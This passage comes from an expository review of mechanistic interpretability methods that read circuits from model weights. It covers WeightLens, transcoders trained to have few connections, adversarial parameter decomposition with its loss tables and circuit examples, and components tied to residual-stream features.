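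The researchers compared this with a circuit traced from a real input, "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature, while the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 directly. A second strong connection, from layer 16, also appeared in both the weights and the traced circuit. "Penh" probably fails to activate the layer-20 feature because it lacks the contribution from layer 18, however well its embedding aligns with that feature.

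The check can also reject a real connection. A feature in layer 3 responds to code that draws charts with matplotlib, a Python library. The weights connect it to an earlier feature for words such as "plots". This connection makes sense, but those words don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own. The token "receptor" does, and it appears in many of the texts that activate the feature most. WeightLens therefore keeps "receptor" and drops the words about charts. The weights can't show whether the connection to "plots" matters in the right context.

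WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions were generally clearer than those based on texts that activate a feature, but they more often missed some of what activates the feature. It did worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context. Training the transcoders requires a dataset, but WeightLens needs no dataset after that.

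### Training features to have few connections

WeightLens searches for the important connections after training. An early-stage project instead trained the features to have few connections. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, along with sparse autoencoders for attention. Each virtual weight had a switch that training could turn off for all inputs. In the resulting model, two features are connected for all inputs or for none, so nobody has to choose a cutoff afterwards.

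The project tested this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. Errors fell as the number of connections rose. In a version with about 100 connections per active feature, many features and connections made sense, but some features had no clear meaning. The researcher doubted that these features and connections revealed much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, and expected an obvious benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

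The method had several problems. Many features never became active, with or without the switches. Each layer passed slightly wrong inputs to the next, so errors built up even with every connection on. The model copied its attention patterns from the original, so it didn't explain how the network determines which tokens to attend to.

Memory is another obstacle, because each pair of layers needs a switch for every pair of features, which comes to a trillion switches if each layer has a million features. The features can also be too specific. If a later feature responds to any animal, it may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others.

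### Splitting a matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's weights but writes each matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For example,

```
 3   1       2   2       1  −1
−1   3   =   1   1   +  −2   2
```

Both matrices on the right have rank one, so each responds to only one pattern in its input. The first computes x₁ + x₂ and writes the result along (2, 1). The second computes x₁ − x₂ and writes it along (1, −2). Only the first gives a nonzero output when the input is (1, 1), and only the second does when the input is (1, −1).

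If these are the only inputs, the computation is sparse even though the original matrix has no zeros. But the weights alone give no reason to prefer this split. We could instead split the matrix into its two columns, which are also rank-one parts, and then both would be active on each input. We need data to determine which split gives the simpler description.

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, plus a small remainder for each matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

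A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while it should be possible to remove one with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, without changing the model's predictions. Training lowers the importance values as far as possible while keeping the predictions accurate.

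### Why must any combination be removable?

Deleting all the unimportant parts together is too easy a test, because two parts that cancel each other out could both be judged unimportant. Braun and colleagues count both as important, since removing either one alone changes the output.

A stricter test requires the output to stay right whether unimportant parts are left on or removed, as it should in a real decomposition. This also rules out decompositions that only memorise answers. Suppose a layer doubles its input. A false decomposition could contain a separate part for every example in the data, each of which doubles its input, and a remainder that makes the total match the original weights. The output is always right if only the matching part is on, but it is four times the input if a part from another example is also on.

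For a subcomponent with importance g, the researchers therefore allow any strength from g to 1. They can't test every combination of strengths, so they try random ones and also search for the combinations that do the most damage. The search can find much larger errors. For example, if 50 unimportant parts each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 others each subtract 0.1, random strengths typically change the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 parts that add to it lowers it by 5.

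The same example shows why the test can also be too strict. An adversary could combine the 100 small effects into a large change even though they might be meaningless interference. The researchers found a theoretical case in which requiring complete robustness rules out a sensible decomposition. They don't know how much robustness is enough and suggest setting the level by the ablations and inputs that someone plans to use.

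### How sparse and accurate was the decomposition?

Only 9,972 of the subcomponents were ever measurably important, and each token used 205 of them (2.1%) on average. The table shows the model's loss with the remainders removed. The last column shows how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
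| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the 205 subcomponents that a typical token uses raises the loss by 0.23, so the model predicts text only as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training.

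The description is also much shorter for one token than for the whole model. Describing each subcomponent takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them take less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices. All 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices, so the decomposition doesn't necessarily compress the network, even though it makes the computation sparse on each input.

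When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. The features of ordinary transcoders, by contrast, kept splitting into narrower ones. This is evidence that the method finds something in the model's weights rather than simply using however many subcomponents are available.

The decomposition withstood only weak attacks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats. This rose to 3.84 nats after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore still changes the predictions a great deal.

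### Six parts or 150?

The adversarial test can also change the size of a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 58.6% probability. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. Without an adversary, they found a set of six, which raised the probability to 89.5%. When an adversary controlled the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.05%.

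Including the adversary in the search gave a graph of 150 subcomponents. The original six still formed its two main paths, one carrying information that the princess is female and the other detecting that a pronoun often follows "lost". Many of the other subcomponents seem to suppress other predictions. The six-subcomponent circuit explains how the model could predict "her", but not why the rest of the network doesn't interfere.

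Even the larger graph is incomplete, since an adversary could lower the probability to 44.3%. The researchers suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same weakness, because it deleted everything outside a circuit without testing other combinations. The replication of the weight-sparse experiments supports this suspicion.

### Editing the smile

A readable part should also be easy to edit. Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, while its predictions after colons in other contexts mostly stayed the same.

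They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes near emoticons than the manual edit, but more in other text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples caused fewer in both places. The researchers picked emoticons because the model had several subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may be harder. The experiment shows that the decomposition can be used to make a predictable change, but not that this is the best way to make one.

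### Tying weights to activation features

Adversarial decomposition is difficult to apply to large models, partly because it evaluates each matrix by the model's final output, many layers later. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) instead train each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's own output. They also tie every component to a feature of the residual stream. An encoder turns the stream into a sparse list of numbers, and each number represents a feature and switches one component on or off.

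The test covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to identify the one that didn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components tied to features | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

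The adversarial method did no better than chance on Gemma and was close to chance on Qwen. Also training it on the matrix's own output raised the scores to only 25% on Gemma and 24% on Qwen.

The new components were also better targets for edits. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for the adversarial method. But before dividing by the score for random removals, the transcoder's edits were almost as selective as the new method's (0.050 against 0.053). Much of the new method's apparent lead over the transcoder therefore comes from its random removals being less selective than the transcoder's.

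These tests measure whether components are meaningful and easy to target, not whether they fully explain the matrix. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their method works on larger models but lacks these safeguards against the misleading circuits described in the previous sections.

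They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, which take at least ten times as many numbers to specify as the matrices. In the circuit for indirect object identification, removing one query component and one key component from an S-Inhibition head largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. This links a known function of the head to specific parts of its weights. Other components were less precise. One responded to any token after a name, although the circuit depends on which name came before.

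### How much of this is still reading?

After decomposing a network, researchers can answer some questions from the weights alone, but usually not all. Braun and colleagues calculated how strongly pairs of query and key subcomponents interact at different distances in the text. One pair interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that these heads use it to attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent confirmed this.

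Even that calculation needed recorded activations to determine the sign of each interaction. The weights gave its strength, but the sign depended on whether the two subcomponents were usually positive or negative when they mattered.

Cao and colleagues rely on data more heavily. They score the connection from component 1 to component 2 as

E[g₂e₁] (u₁ · v₂)

where e₁ is how strongly component 1 writes, and g₂ is 1 when component 2 is on and 0 when it is off. The dot product compares what the first writes with what the second reads, so it comes from the weights. The average comes from running the model. Like the measures used to filter interference weights, the score is zero if the two components are never active together.

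Weight-sparse networks come closest to readable wiring, but finding a circuit in them may still require examples of a task. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified circuit uses only four. Related parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217 edges. The researchers expect that this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.
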